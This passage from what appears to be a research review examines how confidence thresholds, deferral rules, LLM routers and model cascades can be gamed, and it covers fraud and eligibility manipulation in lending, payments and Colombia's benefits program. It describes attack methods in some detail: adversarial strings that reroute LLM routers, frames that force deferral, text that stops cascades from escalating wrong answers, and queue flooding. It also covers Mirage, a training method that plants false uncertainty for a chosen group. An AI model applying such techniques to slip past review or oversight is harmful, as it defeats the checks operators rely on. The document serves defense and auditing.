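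The two teams seem to disagree about ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient than a single network, while Ledda and colleagues found them the least robust of the methods they compared. Part of the difference may come from the size of the changes. In Galil and El-Yaniv's white-box tests at ε = 0.0005, the area under the curve (lower is better) was 134 for ten networks and 269 for one. At ε = 0.005, the areas were 511 and 555, so ensembles had lost most of their advantage. The smallest change Ledda and colleagues tried was about 0.004. They also compared ensembles with dropout, not with a single network, and measured how far uncertainty fell rather than how well it separated right predictions from wrong ones.

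Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested attacks that make a classifier underconfident or overconfident without changing its predicted labels. A model is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error, the usual measure of miscalibration, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. For a ResNet50 network that was 88% accurate on images in 100 classes, underconfidence attacks raised this error from 5% to 54%, while overconfidence attacks raised it to only 12%.

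That comparison understates the harm overconfidence attacks would do to an approval gate. A model that is right 88% of the time and always certain is overconfident by only 12 percentage points on average, but no threshold can filter out its mistakes. Obadinma and colleagues raised the network's average confidence from 91.6% to 99.6%. For the average to be that high, at most about 4% of the images can have scored below 90%. The network got 12% of the images wrong, so most of its mistakes must have scored 90% or higher.

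Raising a network's confidence takes more queries than lowering it. The researchers selected images on which a network was about 90% confident and tried to move its confidence by ten percentage points in each direction. With ResNet50 on the first collection, lowering confidence took an average of 8.5 queries and raising it took 36.5. On traffic signs, the averages were 12 and 99. With the Vision Transformer, a newer type of network, they were 20 and 884 on the first collection. When ResNet50 started from 80% confidence on the first collection, the averages were much closer, at 6.5 and 9.8.

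The way classifiers produce probabilities partly explains this. A two-class model typically calculates the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and converts them to a probability p. Going from 90% down to 80% changes the log-odds by 0.8, but going from 90% up to 99% changes them by 2.4. A very high threshold therefore makes an overconfidence attack harder, though perhaps not hard enough, since 36.5 queries is still few for an attacker who can see the scores.

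Programs that detect adversarial images are less reliable against these attacks. *ML-LOO* (2019) had noted that one detector, based on local intrinsic dimensionality, fails when the classifier's confidence on attacked images varies. Obadinma and colleagues measured detection on a scale where 50% is guessing. Against black-box attacks on the 100-class images, the same detector scored 90% when the attack changed labels and 64% when it only raised confidence. Another detector fell from 100% to 52%. The white-box overconfidence attack was easier to detect, and that second detector scored 94% against it.

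### From images to forms

All of these experiments used images, and Galil and El-Yaniv's example of a lending company is hypothetical. The goal of MaxConfidence applies just as well to a loan application, since it only requires a score and a set of possible changes. But most of the measurements concern tiny changes to pixels, and an ε of 0.005 has no equivalent on a form, whose fields share no common scale. Many models for forms also consist of decision trees, which have no useful gradient, so the attacker would have to find good values by trial and error.

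The difference between changing a label and passing a high threshold matters more on a form, because larger lies are riskier. In a simple lending model, for example, every $1,000 of stated income might add 0.1 to the log-odds of approval, and an applicant might start with an approval score of 20%.

| Approval score needed | Overstatement of income |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | $13,900 |
| 95% | $43,300 |
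| 99% | $59,800 |

An attacker who only needed an ordinary adversarial example would stop at the first row. To be approved without review at a threshold of 95%, the applicant has to exaggerate three times as much as in that row. Although a high threshold doesn't deter someone editing pixels, it can therefore deter this kind of fraud, unless the applicant can combine small lies in several fields.

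An attack that keeps every label the same, such as ACE, can move a model's existing mistakes past the threshold but can't add new ones, whether the inputs are images or forms. This limit doesn't apply to fraudsters who change labels or submit new bad items.

### Confidence that language models state in words

Many language models do not give users access to their internal probabilities, so some systems ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage alongside its answer. An operator could use this number as an approval score. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tests how easily changes to the text can alter this stated confidence. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with further checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. All four models are now old.

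One of their results suggests that a threshold may not catch ordinary adversarial examples in text. They used sentences from a standard test of whether a text is positive or negative, along with versions that other researchers had altered to cause mistakes. The altered sentences reduced accuracy, but the models' stated confidence fell by at most 5%, even though nobody had designed the changes to keep it high. Image classifiers, by contrast, often lose confidence near the point where the label changes.

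Obadinma and Zhu then designed attacks to lower a model's stated confidence. Some remove the words of a question one at a time to find those that most affect the stated percentage, then replace those words with synonyms or introduce typing errors. Another makes random substitutions, swaps and deletions. These random changes lowered confidence on 42.5% of questions, by an average of 17.6 percentage points, when results were averaged over three sets of questions, several ways of asking for confidence and the two main models. On GPT-4o, they lowered it on 38% of questions, by 11 points. They also changed many answers, including 42% of those that the two main models had originally got right.

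A separate attack adds a string of words to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. It starts with random selections from about 2,000 words related to uncertainty, keeps the strings that lower confidence most, and repeatedly recombines and alters them. The best string lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence on one set of questions by almost 30 points. The same string works on many questions, but the attacker has to get it into the system prompt, so an applicant who controls only the text of an application would be limited to the first kind of attack.

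These attacks would help someone who wants to force reviews or make a system pass its questions to a more expensive model. Obadinma and Zhu did not try to raise confidence in wrong answers, so they report no success rate for it. The same search could do this by looking for changes that increase the stated percentage.

An attacker might not have to raise a model's stated confidence very far. GPT-3.5 stated an average confidence of between 90% and 97%, except when asked for its confidence at each step of its reasoning. If its wrong answers get numbers in that range too, many of them will pass a threshold of 90% without any attack on the confidence. Asking for confidence at each step produced lower and more varied numbers, but also made them easier to push down. With this method, the random changes lowered GPT-3.5's confidence on 59% to 71% of questions, compared with 9% to 19% when the model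 simply gave an answer and a percentage.

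## Attacks on the decision to send a case for review

A gate that compares one confidence score with a threshold uses the same number for its prediction and its decision to defer. Other systems use a separate deferral model to decide which cases need a person or a stronger model. An attacker can target the deferral model without changing the prediction.

Such an attack can let a bad item escape the review that would have caught it, or fill the queue with needless cases that delay everyone else's. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) estimates that a person takes about 1,000 times as long as a model to classify an input. A system that handles its ordinary traffic easily may therefore stall if an attacker forces even a small part of that traffic into review.

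### Choosing between a model and an expert

Chow's rule gives every abstention the same cost. Learning to defer also considers how well the expert would do on the case at hand. For a classifier that is already trained, *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives the best rule as:

defer if E[loss of the model | x] − E[loss of the expert | x] > c

where c is the price of consulting the expert. Say that a model has a 10% chance of misjudging an application, a reviewer has a 2% chance, and c is 5 percentage points. The gap is 8 points, so the system defers. If the reviewer had a 7% chance of error on that kind of application, the model would decide, even though it is just as uncertain as before.

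Nobody knows these expected losses exactly, so developers train a rule on past cases. In the two-stage version, they fix the model and the experts first, and then train a "rejector" that scores each of them and sends the case to the one with the highest score. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, designed two attacks on the rejector. Both look for a small change to the input:

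- The untargeted attack sends the case to anyone other than the best choice.
- The targeted attack sends it to a particular expert. The attacker might share in that expert's fees, for example, or know that the expert is weak.

The analysis assumes that the changes do not affect the model's or the experts' predictions, so any loss of accuracy comes from misrouting.

Their defense, SARD, adds a penalty to the rejector's training:

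training loss = ordinary deferral loss + ν · (largest shift in the score gaps that a small input change can cause)

The score gaps are the differences between the scores of the model and the experts, and ν sets the weight of the penalty. Montreuil and colleagues compared SARD with earlier methods on classifying photographs into 100 classes, predicting house prices, and detecting objects in pictures.

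| Task and measure | Method | No attack | Untargeted attack | Worst targeted attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs, accuracy | Earlier | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| | SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| House prices, error (lower is better) | Earlier | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| | SARD | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Object detection, average precision | Earlier | 44.4 | 9.7 | 17.4 |
| | SARD | 43.9 | 39.0 | 39.5 |

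On photographs, the earlier method did worst when attacks sent cases to a deliberately weak expert. SARD prevented most of the damage. When nobody attacked, it lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on photographs and hardly at all on the other two tasks. If every error matters equally, SARD is worth using on photographs only when untargeted attacks affect more than about 15% of inputs.

Every expert in these tests was simulated or was another model. The tests measured how misrouting affects accuracy, but not what happens when an expert has too many cases. *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to systems that train the predictor and the deferral rule together, where an attack can flip the prediction as well as the deferral decision.

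### Forcing a router to use the expensive model

Businesses that build on language models face a similar choice between a cheap model and an expensive one. A router scores each question's difficulty before any model answers, and sends the question to the expensive model if the score reaches a threshold. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) tested whether users can force a router to choose the expensive model. An attacker might want to run up a business's costs, or to get the expensive model's answers from a service priced on the assumption that most questions go to the cheap one.

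Their attack adds the same short string of text to every question. They tested it on four openly available routers, with thresholds set to send about half the questions to the stronger model. When the attacker had full knowledge of the router, the string moved between 73% and 100% of the remaining questions to the stronger model, depending on the router and the set of questions. Telling the router to treat a question as complex did not work well. Strings developed on one router and used on another were less reliable, moving between 16% and 82% of the questions in a multiple-choice set.

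The added text rarely made the answers worse. With GPT-4 as the stronger model, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 62–68% to 85–90%.

Shafran and colleagues also tried 40 of these strings on commercial routers, using 72 open-ended questions:

- Unify normally sent about half of the questions to GPT-4o. The strings moved 79% to 91% of the others there on average, and the total cost rose by a factor of 1.7.
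- NotDiamond already sent 82% to GPT-4o. The strings moved only 15% to 21% of the others.
- OpenRouter normally sent 4% to GPT-4o. Nine of the strings sent every question there, which raised the cost from $0.03 to $0.25.

*RerouteGuard* (2026) tested attacks that send questions to the stronger model, which raises the operator's costs, and attacks that send them to the weaker model, which lowers the quality of the answers.

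Attackers can get past a filter for unnatural text. For one router, such a filter caught 97% of the altered questions and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones. Shafran and colleagues then designed strings that scored as more natural, and the same filter caught none of them, although some of the new strings sent fewer questions to the expensive model. They also suggest looking for users whose questions go to that model unusually often, but attackers can evade this by opening many accounts, as they do when probing for a threshold.

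### Lowering the confidence of a cheap model

In a cascade, a small model answers first, and the system passes the question to a stronger model only if the small model's confidence falls below a threshold. An approval gate follows the same rule, with a reviewer in place of the stronger model. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked cascades that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The cascades used small and large versions of two model families, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL.

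The attacker had access to the small model's internal scores but did not know the cascade's confidence measure or threshold. The attacker put a patterned frame around each image, leaving the picture inside intact so that the large model could still answer. The frame was 16 pixels wide on an image 448 pixels across and covered about 14% of the area, so a person would easily notice it.

Liu and colleagues tested three measures of confidence: the probability of the chosen answer, the typical probability of each word in the response, and the agreement among five responses to the same question. For all three, the attack sent nearly all questions to the large model at most threshold settings. On one set of questions, the average probability of the chosen answer fell from 87% to 4% for Gemma and from 73% to 9% for Qwen. The word-probability measure fell less, from 0.86 to 0.49 for Gemma, but that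 was still enough to send most questions to the large model.

The attack also made the cascade more accurate. With a threshold set to defer 10% of ordinary questions, the Gemma cascade's accuracy rose from 74% to 90% on one set of questions and from 40% to 55% on another. An operator who monitored only accuracy would see an improvement while paying for the large model almost every time. Compressing the images weakened the attack more than adding noise or reducing the number of colors did, but it did not restore normal behavior.

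Someone who submits a good item to an approval gate gains little by forcing a review, which only adds a delay. The attack would appeal more to a saboteur, or to an applicant who expects human reviewers to be more lenient than the model. Reviewers might notice a strange frame immediately, but by then the case has already reached the queue and taken some of their time.

### Keeping wrong answers from a stronger model

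In some cascades, a separate small model reads the question and the first answer, then decides whether to stop or continue. An attacker who wants a wrong answer to stand must therefore mislead both models. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) presents an attack that tries to do this by adding text to the question. Some of the text is meant to make the first answer wrong, and some to control the decision. The attack also tries to keep the second kind of text from undoing the effect of the first.

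The attacker can choose what share of the wrong answers goes on to the stronger model. At 0%, the attack tries to keep them all from a second look. At 100%, it tries to send every question onward and raise costs. On a set of news headlines that a two-stage cascade had to classify, the results were:

| Condition | Accuracy | Average cost per question (relative units) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 78.0% | 13.4 |
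| Attack that stops wrong answers early | 23.0% | 7.3 |
| Attack that sends everything onward | 63.0% | 22.5 |

The more harmful attack cut the cascade's costs by 46%, so an operator who watches spending might mistake it for a gain in efficiency. Sending everything onward raised costs by 67%, which is much easier to notice. Across all tests, accuracy fell by as much as 84.6% of its original value, and costs rose by as much as 148.9%.

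Another result shows how much of the damage comes from the decision to stop. In one two-stage cascade, the attack reduced the share of correct decisions to stop or continue from 86.5% to 18%. The altered questions lowered the stronger model's accuracy to 63% when it answered them all by itself, but the cascade's accuracy fell to 21%. The difference can be written as:

cascade error − stronger model's error = P(stop early) · (cheap model's error − stronger model's error)

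where both errors on the right are measured only on the questions that stop early. The attacker can increase this difference by stopping more questions early, or by choosing which ones stop so that the cheap model does especially badly on them. For an approval gate, the same formula compares the gate's error rate on approved items with the rate reviewers would have had on those items.

Sun and colleagues argue from this formula that a cascade is less accurate than its strongest model even without an attack. They assume that the strongest model is at least as accurate as the others on every group of questions that stop early in the cascade, and more accurate on at least one group. This assumption cannot have held in that example, because the cascade scored 78% before the attack and the stronger model alone scored 76%. The weakness under attack is much clearer than any weakness in normal use.

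The attack also worked on some models it was not designed for. Text developed on cascades of open models reduced the accuracy of cascades of commercial models from 91–94% to 74–76%. Costs fell by 15% to 45%.

Filters offered a poor trade-off. The most effective filter flagged text with an unusual ratio of characters to tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At its strictest setting, it stopped about 80% of attacks but also interfered with 46% of ordinary questions. If an approval gate sent everything such a filter flagged to human reviewers, the filter alone would flood their queue.

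### When reviews exceed capacity

The studies of routers and cascades assume that the stronger model can always handle another question, but human reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases. A flood of needless cases can lead an operator to approve more bad items.

Suppose that a gate receives 100,000 items a day, approves 90,000 and sends 10,000 to reviewers, who can handle 11,000. An attacker starts submitting 3,000 harmless items a day, designed to score well below the approval threshold so that they go to review. The backlog grows by 2,000 items a day, and after five days 10,000 cases are waiting, nearly a full day's work. To stop the growth, the operator lowers the threshold until another 2,000 items pass each day. If 3% of those are bad, 60 bad items a day now skip review.

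| Per day | Normal | Flood | Flood with lower threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items received | 100,000 | 103,000 | 103,000 |
| Items sent to review | 10,000 | 13,000 | 11,000 |
| Growth of backlog | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Items approved automatically | 90,000 | 90,000 | 92,000 |
| Bad items approved | 90 | 90 | 150 |
| Selective risk | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.16% |

The attacker's items in the queue are harmless, but bad approvals rise by two-thirds. Lowering the threshold releases genuine doubtful cases from the queue, while the attacker's items stay because they score too low to pass even the new threshold. The attacker can then submit bad items that would have fallen just short of the old threshold.

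If each wrong approval costs $500, the expected loss on each of the 2,000 released items is $15. Lowering the threshold therefore makes sense only if an extra review costs more than $15, if no extra reviewers are available, or if the delay is very costly.

An operator could also limit how many reviews each account can trigger, similar to the per-user limits Shafran and colleagues suggest for routers. This would protect the queue from a few busy accounts, but honest users with unusual cases would reach the limit too.

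### False uncertainty created by the owner

A system's owner can also abuse the system's option to abstain. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, imagine a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender labels them "uncertain" and sends them into a slow, demanding review, hoping they give up. Regulators then see fewer refusals and may not suspect discrimination.

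To show that this is possible, Rabanser and colleagues designed a training method called Mirage. It trains the model normally on most people, but for a chosen group it aims for a low probability on the correct label:

target probability of the correct label = ε + (1 − ε)/C

where C is the number of labels and ε is a small positive number. With two labels and ε = 0.2, the target is 60%. The correct label still has the highest probability, so the model's accuracy hardly changes, but an approval threshold of 95% would send nearly everyone in the group to review.

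In a test on loan data, the chosen group was people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the data. The model's accuracy in this group was 93.6% without Mirage and 93.7% with it, so an auditor checking accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

An audit of calibration can find the problem, because a model should not be right 94% of the time when it is only 60% confident. The proposed check, Confidential Guardian, runs the model on a reference set of cases with known answers and groups the predictions by confidence. It then compares average confidence with accuracy in each group and fails the model if any gap exceeds the auditor's limit.

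Checking each confidence range separately is important when the targeted group is small. In the loan test, Mirage raised the average calibration error across all predictions from 0.9% to only 2.9%, but the error in the affected range was 11 percentage points. It would probably have been about three times as large if that range had not also included people the model was genuinely uncertain about.

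Lenders may not want to show their models to an auditor, so the check uses a zero-knowledge proof. This is a cryptographic method that lets one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The procedure has three steps:

1. The lender commits to a particular model, which fixes it without disclosing it.
2. The lender proves that this model produced the confidence scores on the reference set.
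3. Both parties learn whether the model passed, and the auditor learns nothing else about it.

Proving that the lender ran its model correctly would not be enough without the calibration test, because Mirage builds the false uncertainty into the model itself.

The proof takes longer for larger models. For the loan model, it took 0.42 seconds per case on a laptop, so a reference set of 10,000 cases would take about 70 minutes. For a larger model that estimates age from photographs of faces, it would take an estimated 333 seconds per case, or about 39 days for 10,000 cases.

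The audit can also miss the manipulation if the reference set contains few people from the targeted group, and the auditor may not know which group to look for. A larger ε makes Mirage harder to detect, but it also lowers confidence less, so the lender has more trouble separating the group from other applicants. A model can fail the test because it is poorly calibrated by accident, so failure does not prove bad intent. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate further.

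A lender with a well-calibrated model could pass the test and still treat some applicants unfairly by making their reviews slower or more demanding. An auditor would need records of waiting times and outcomes to detect this.

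## Threshold gaming in payments, lending and public benefits

As with images, changing a loan application just enough to flip the model's label usually leaves its score too low to pass the approval threshold. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) ran into this when they attacked a credit model in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*. They trained decision trees on the German Credit dataset, a public collection of 1,000 loan applications, 300 of them labeled bad risks. They used a risk cutoff of 0.192, which is equivalent to an approval threshold of 80.8%. At this threshold, the model caught 82 of the bad applications in the test set, or 91%.

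The researchers ran three attacks from a standard software toolkit on those 82 applications. The toolkit stops an attack once the new label has more than half the probability, which was too early every time, so none of the altered applications passed. When the researchers set the attacks to use the real threshold, all three got every application approved.

### Applications that have to make sense

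Many of the successful applications contained impossible values, such as a fraction in a yes-or-no field. One attack produced such values 48% of the time and another 87% of the time. Cartella and colleagues then made the attacks correct these values at every step, and all the attacks still succeeded. The researchers also locked four fields they assumed an applicant could not change, including age and credit history, and penalized changes to the ten fields a human investigator would be most likely to check.

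The penalty helped one attack much more than the others. Across the 82 applications, it cut the number of checked fields that attack changed from 592 to 214, or from about seven per application to fewer than three. The total rose slightly to 228 after the researchers locked the four fields. Another attack changed fewer than two checked fields per application with or without the penalty. These counts only approximate what reviewers would notice. In one example that the researchers call highly imperceptible, changing a single field from a small checking account balance to no checking account raised the approval score from 72.5% to 87.3%. A bank could easily verify that information for its own customers.

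Cartella and colleagues also tested a working fraud system, about which they disclose almost nothing. They designed 44 fraudulent transactions on a substitute model and submitted them to the real one. The real model gave 35 a safer score than the originals and approved six without human review. Six out of 44 is 13.6%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 27%. The researchers suggest aiming for a safer score than the threshold requires, to allow for differences between the substitute and the real model.

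A newer benchmark shows how much the results depend on when an attack takes the rules of a form into account. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, attacked a neural network trained on records from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender. In a valid record, the monthly installment has to agree with the other terms of the loan:

installment = L · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

where L is the amount borrowed, r is the monthly interest rate and t is the number of months. An attack that ignored such rules changed thousands of predictions, but on average only 3.7 of the altered records were valid. When the attack recalculated the installment after each step, it produced 2,071 valid records with changed predictions. When the researchers also restricted it to fields that a borrower could influence, such as income and the purpose of the loan, it produced 2,832.

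The attacker changed about 2,830 predictions with or without the restriction, but did better with it because leaving the other fields alone kept every record valid. A lender that only filtered out the invalid records from the first attack would have concluded that its model was nearly immune.

The restriction had the opposite effect on a dataset of online payments, where it cut the number of valid successes from 93.7 to 4.3. That model relied mostly on information that the attacker could not change. An operator can therefore learn a lot about its exposure by checking how much the approval score depends on fields that applicants fill in themselves. The counts need some caution because they include every changed prediction, so some may be good loans that the model reclassified as bad, and because the limit on the size of each change was in statistical units rather than money.

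*Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports that an attack that sees only a model's decisions succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model tested on a credit card approval dataset. That rate measures only how easily someone can change the model's output. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) notes that its simulated attacks do not fully capture borrowers' incentives or lenders' checks.

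### Stolen cards and chosen victims

A thief with a stolen card can choose the amount and the shop but usually cannot see the cardholder's past payments, which the fraud model uses for comparison. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed for this situation. A program proposes a payment, learns only whether it passed, and adjusts its next proposal. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the program is rewarded for each successful fraud. The payments don't have to look natural to a person, because investigators see only those that the system flags.

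The thief cannot rehearse. Every query is a real attempt at fraud, and a failure may get the card blocked. Lunghi and colleagues therefore counted successes from the first attempt onward. On simulated payments, with the histories of both the card and the payment terminal hidden from the attacker, the success rates were:

| Type of detector | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
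| Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Random forest (a group of decision trees that vote) | 24% | 25% | 28% |

If each failure meant losing one card, 4,000 attempts would use up about 120 cards against the neural network and 2,880 against the random forest. Both detectors had caught about the same share of ordinary fraud, so testing them on past fraud would not have revealed this difference.

The gap was smaller on real European card payments from 2013. With half the fields hidden and another quarter fixed, the attack succeeded 96% of the time against the neural network and 64% of the time against the random forest. The fields were anonymous, so the researchers had to choose at random which ones the attacker controlled. They also balanced the data so that half the payments were fraudulent, although fewer than one in 500 of the original payments were. The researchers did not retrain the detectors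 during the attack. The results are better evidence of which type of model is easier to fool than of how often a thief would get past a bank.

A thief who has taken over many accounts can also choose which ones to use. Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023) studied this in *FRAUDability* by adding simulated fraud to 3.2 million real purchases from an online shopping platform. They trained a model to predict how much a thief could take from each customer undetected, then compared attacks on the 100 most promising accounts with attacks on random accounts. In their main test, the attacker had data on 1,921 customers.

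| Type of fraudulent purchase | Random accounts | Chosen accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random details: share undetected | 24% | 38% |
| Random details: average amount taken | €215 | €574 |
| Designed for profit: share undetected | 87% | 92% |
| Designed for profit: average amount taken | €2,747 | €3,602 |

Choosing which victims' accounts to use raised the profit by 166% when the purchases were random and by 31% when they were designed. The 54% in the paper's abstract is close to the gain for someone with data on all 6,400 customers in the study. Designing the purchases made a much larger difference than choosing the accounts.

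The most exposed customers tended to make large, irregular and infrequent purchases, so the detector modeled their normal behavior poorly. A single threshold therefore protects customers unequally, even when the average error rate is low. Doytshman and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds or extra identity checks for exposed accounts. Honest customers with irregular habits would then face more delays.

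### Amazon's moving threshold

Amazon uses a threshold that depends on the value of the order. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system in production at the company that decides whether to pass an order or send it to an investigator. It compares the expected profit from each choice. If s(x) is the probability that the order is honest, the rule is:

approve if s(x) > (v · d − c) / (v · (m + d) + f)

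where v is the value of the order, d is the fraction of that value lost if a fraud passes, m is the profit margin, c is the cost of an investigation and f is the cost of annoying an honest customer. With a margin of 10%, a loss of 90%, a $5 investigation and a $10 cost of annoyance, the thresholds would be:

| Value of order | Approval threshold |
| --- | --- |
| $5 | None: every order passes |
| $50 | 67% |
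| $500 | 87% |
| $5,000 | 90% |

This makes sense when each order is considered alone, but it gives a fraudster a reason to split a large theft into small ones. Someone who wants $5,000 worth of goods could place 100 orders of $50, each needing a score of only 67%. A shop that automatically refunds small claims based on a photograph is exposed in the same way, because a claimant can generate a picture of damaged goods for almost nothing.

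Bank customers have long used the same trick with cash. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime called structuring. A bank must also treat several cash deposits in one day as a single transaction if it knows that they are for the same person and total more than $10,000. A merchant could similarly apply its threshold to the running total for each customer or delivery address.

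Butler and colleagues expect fraudulent orders to gather just inside the line between passing and investigation, because fraudsters probe the system until they find it. FraudFox therefore learns more from orders near the line. When the true label of an order arrives, its weight in the next update of the model is:

weight = β · e^(−αD)

where D is the order's distance from the line, and α and β are settings that the operator chooses. An order on the line gets the full weight β, and the weight shrinks quickly with distance. A chart in the paper shows lower fraud losses after the system's introduction, but the text gives no figures. Nor does it count how many frauds actually gathered near the line, which it shows only in an illustration.

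### Counting cases on each side of a cutoff

Economists use the term "bunching" for an excess of cases just on the favorable side of a cutoff, and they measure it in other settings as well. Without manipulation, the number of cases usually changes smoothly from one score to the next, so a sudden jump at the cutoff suggests that somebody moved cases across it. The standard density test, which Justin McCrary published in 2008, fits a smooth curve to the counts on each side and compares their heights at the cutoff.

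Suppose that an approval threshold is 95 on a scale of 100, and that about 480 items would normally fall into each one-point band around it. An operator finds 380 items between 94 and 95, and 580 between 95 and 96. When the counts are nearly flat, a simple version of the test needs only these two numbers:

jump = ln(580/380) = 0.42

standard error ≈ √(1/580 + 1/380) = 0.066

The jump is more than six times its standard error, and chance alone rarely produces a ratio above two. About 100 items seem to have crossed the threshold. The test can't identify which of the 580 items in that band they are, and most of the 580 would have passed anyway.

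Several innocent causes can produce the same pattern. The scoring formula may generate some values more often than others. People who expect to fall just short may not apply. Others may correct a genuine mistake after a rejection, or pay off a debt because they know that doing so will qualify them.

A smooth count near the threshold doesn't rule out gaming either. Attackers who overshoot to be safe, as Cartella and colleagues recommend, get scores spread over a higher range. An attacker who always submits the same successful item may create a spike, but far above the threshold and outside the range the test covers.

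### Colombia's poverty score

One of the largest measured cases of bunching comes from a public benefits program in Colombia. In the 1990s, the country began interviewing households and giving each family a poverty score from 0 (the poorest) to 100. Urban families that scored 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined records collected between 1994 and 2003 on about 18 million people in urban areas.

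Local officials conducted the interviews and processed the results. Sometime after July 1997, the government gave them the formula for the score. A sharp drop in the number of people with scores just above 47 appeared in 1998 and grew over the following years. Before then, the clearest oddity was a surge of interviews around local elections, when many people still believed an interview was enough to qualify.

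Camacho and Conover tested several innocent explanations:

- The formula might naturally produce more scores just below 47. They calculated the scores for all of its roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump.
- The recession of 1999 might have made more people poor. Separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, showed no jump at 47 when the researchers applied the same formula.
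- Officials might have started to visit poorer places. The mix of towns and neighborhoods did not change enough to explain the pattern, and such a change would shift the whole distribution without cutting it off at 47.

The timing of the jump is strong evidence too, because few other explanations would make it appear just after officials received the formula.

Most of the cheating happened before the computer calculated the score. When Camacho and Conover recalculated scores from the recorded answers, the results usually matched the recorded scores and the jump at 47 remained, so somebody must have falsified the answers. They flagged about 415,000 people in groups of families with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a representative survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighborhoods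 on a single day, all with a score of 31. A density test at 47 would not have found that group, so it helps to check for repeated answers too.

The jump was larger where elections were close, but only in the six months before an election, when an increase of one standard deviation in political competition went with an increase of 0.18 standard deviations in the jump. This fits the researchers' explanation that local politicians exchanged benefits for votes. By a rough estimate, about three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. The cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover acknowledge that some of those people may have needed the help, so the estimate measures manipulation more directly than waste.

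### Loan officers who tried again

Insiders also manipulated the score at a large European bank. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied 242,011 consumer loan applications from 2008 to 2010. Loan officers entered the applicant's details, and a computer gave a rating from 1 (best) to 24. It automatically rejected any application that missed the cutoff. The officers could not overrule it, but they could change the details and try again. Their bonuses depended on the number, size and terms of the loans they made, not on whether the borrowers repaid.

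Officers ran the ratings 442,255 times, an average of 1.83 times per application. In one case, a customer who wanted to borrow €4,000 had liabilities of €23,000 and received a rating one notch short of the cutoff. The officer raised the customer's recorded monthly income by €50 and reduced the recorded liabilities to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then corrected the liabilities to €19,000, saw the application fail again, put back the false figure of €10,000 and made the loan.

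When the bank tightened its cutoff from 14 to 11 at the start of 2009, the jump in trials moved to the new cutoff. This natural experiment suggests that the extra trials came from the cutoff itself, not from something peculiar about applicants with a rating of 15.

| | Cutoff at 14 (2008) | Cutoff at 11 (from 2009) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average trials when the first rating just passed | 2.09 | 1.93 |
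| Average trials when it fell one notch short | 3.23 | 2.76 |
| Defaults among loans that just passed, one or two trials | 7.1% | 7.8% |
| Defaults among loans that just passed, three or more trials | 12.2% | 10.1% |

Default rates over 12 months help separate cheating from honest correction. Correcting a mistake should make a rating more accurate, so loans with the same final rating should default equally often, however many trials they took. But borrowers who narrowly passed after three or more trials defaulted considerably more often. Among loans well clear of the cutoff, the number of trials made no significant difference to defaults. Defaults were also more common when the trials followed one another quickly, and when the officer had reduced the applicant's costs or debts. Leaving out a debt is easier than adding income, which needs a supporting document.

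The effect on the bank's loans as a whole was smaller. Berg and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of trials raised the default rate by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, from an average of 2.5%. The bank checked the paperwork for a random sample of loans, so officers ran some risk of being caught, but the checks did not stop the practice.

The bank's official systems kept only the last trial for each loan. The researchers could see the earlier ones only because a risk management system, which the bank rarely used for this purpose, had saved every trial. An operator that wants to detect this kind of gaming should keep every attempt, including its time and the fields that changed. These records can show how someone adjusted a particular application to pass, which a count of final scores can't.

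### Public rules and learned scores

The Colombian officials had the formula for the score, so they could work out which answers would bring a family below 47. A learned score is harder to game precisely because its formula may combine hundreds of fields, the operator can keep it secret, and retraining changes it. Attackers may therefore allow a margin for error, which makes any bunching at the threshold less sharp.

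Secrecy helps less when people can retry, as the European loan officers did. Colombia adopted a new questionnaire and a secret formula in 2003, but Camacho and Conover cite other researchers' finding that individuals manipulated the new system too. People can guess that owning less will make them look poorer, even if they don't know how many points each possession adds.

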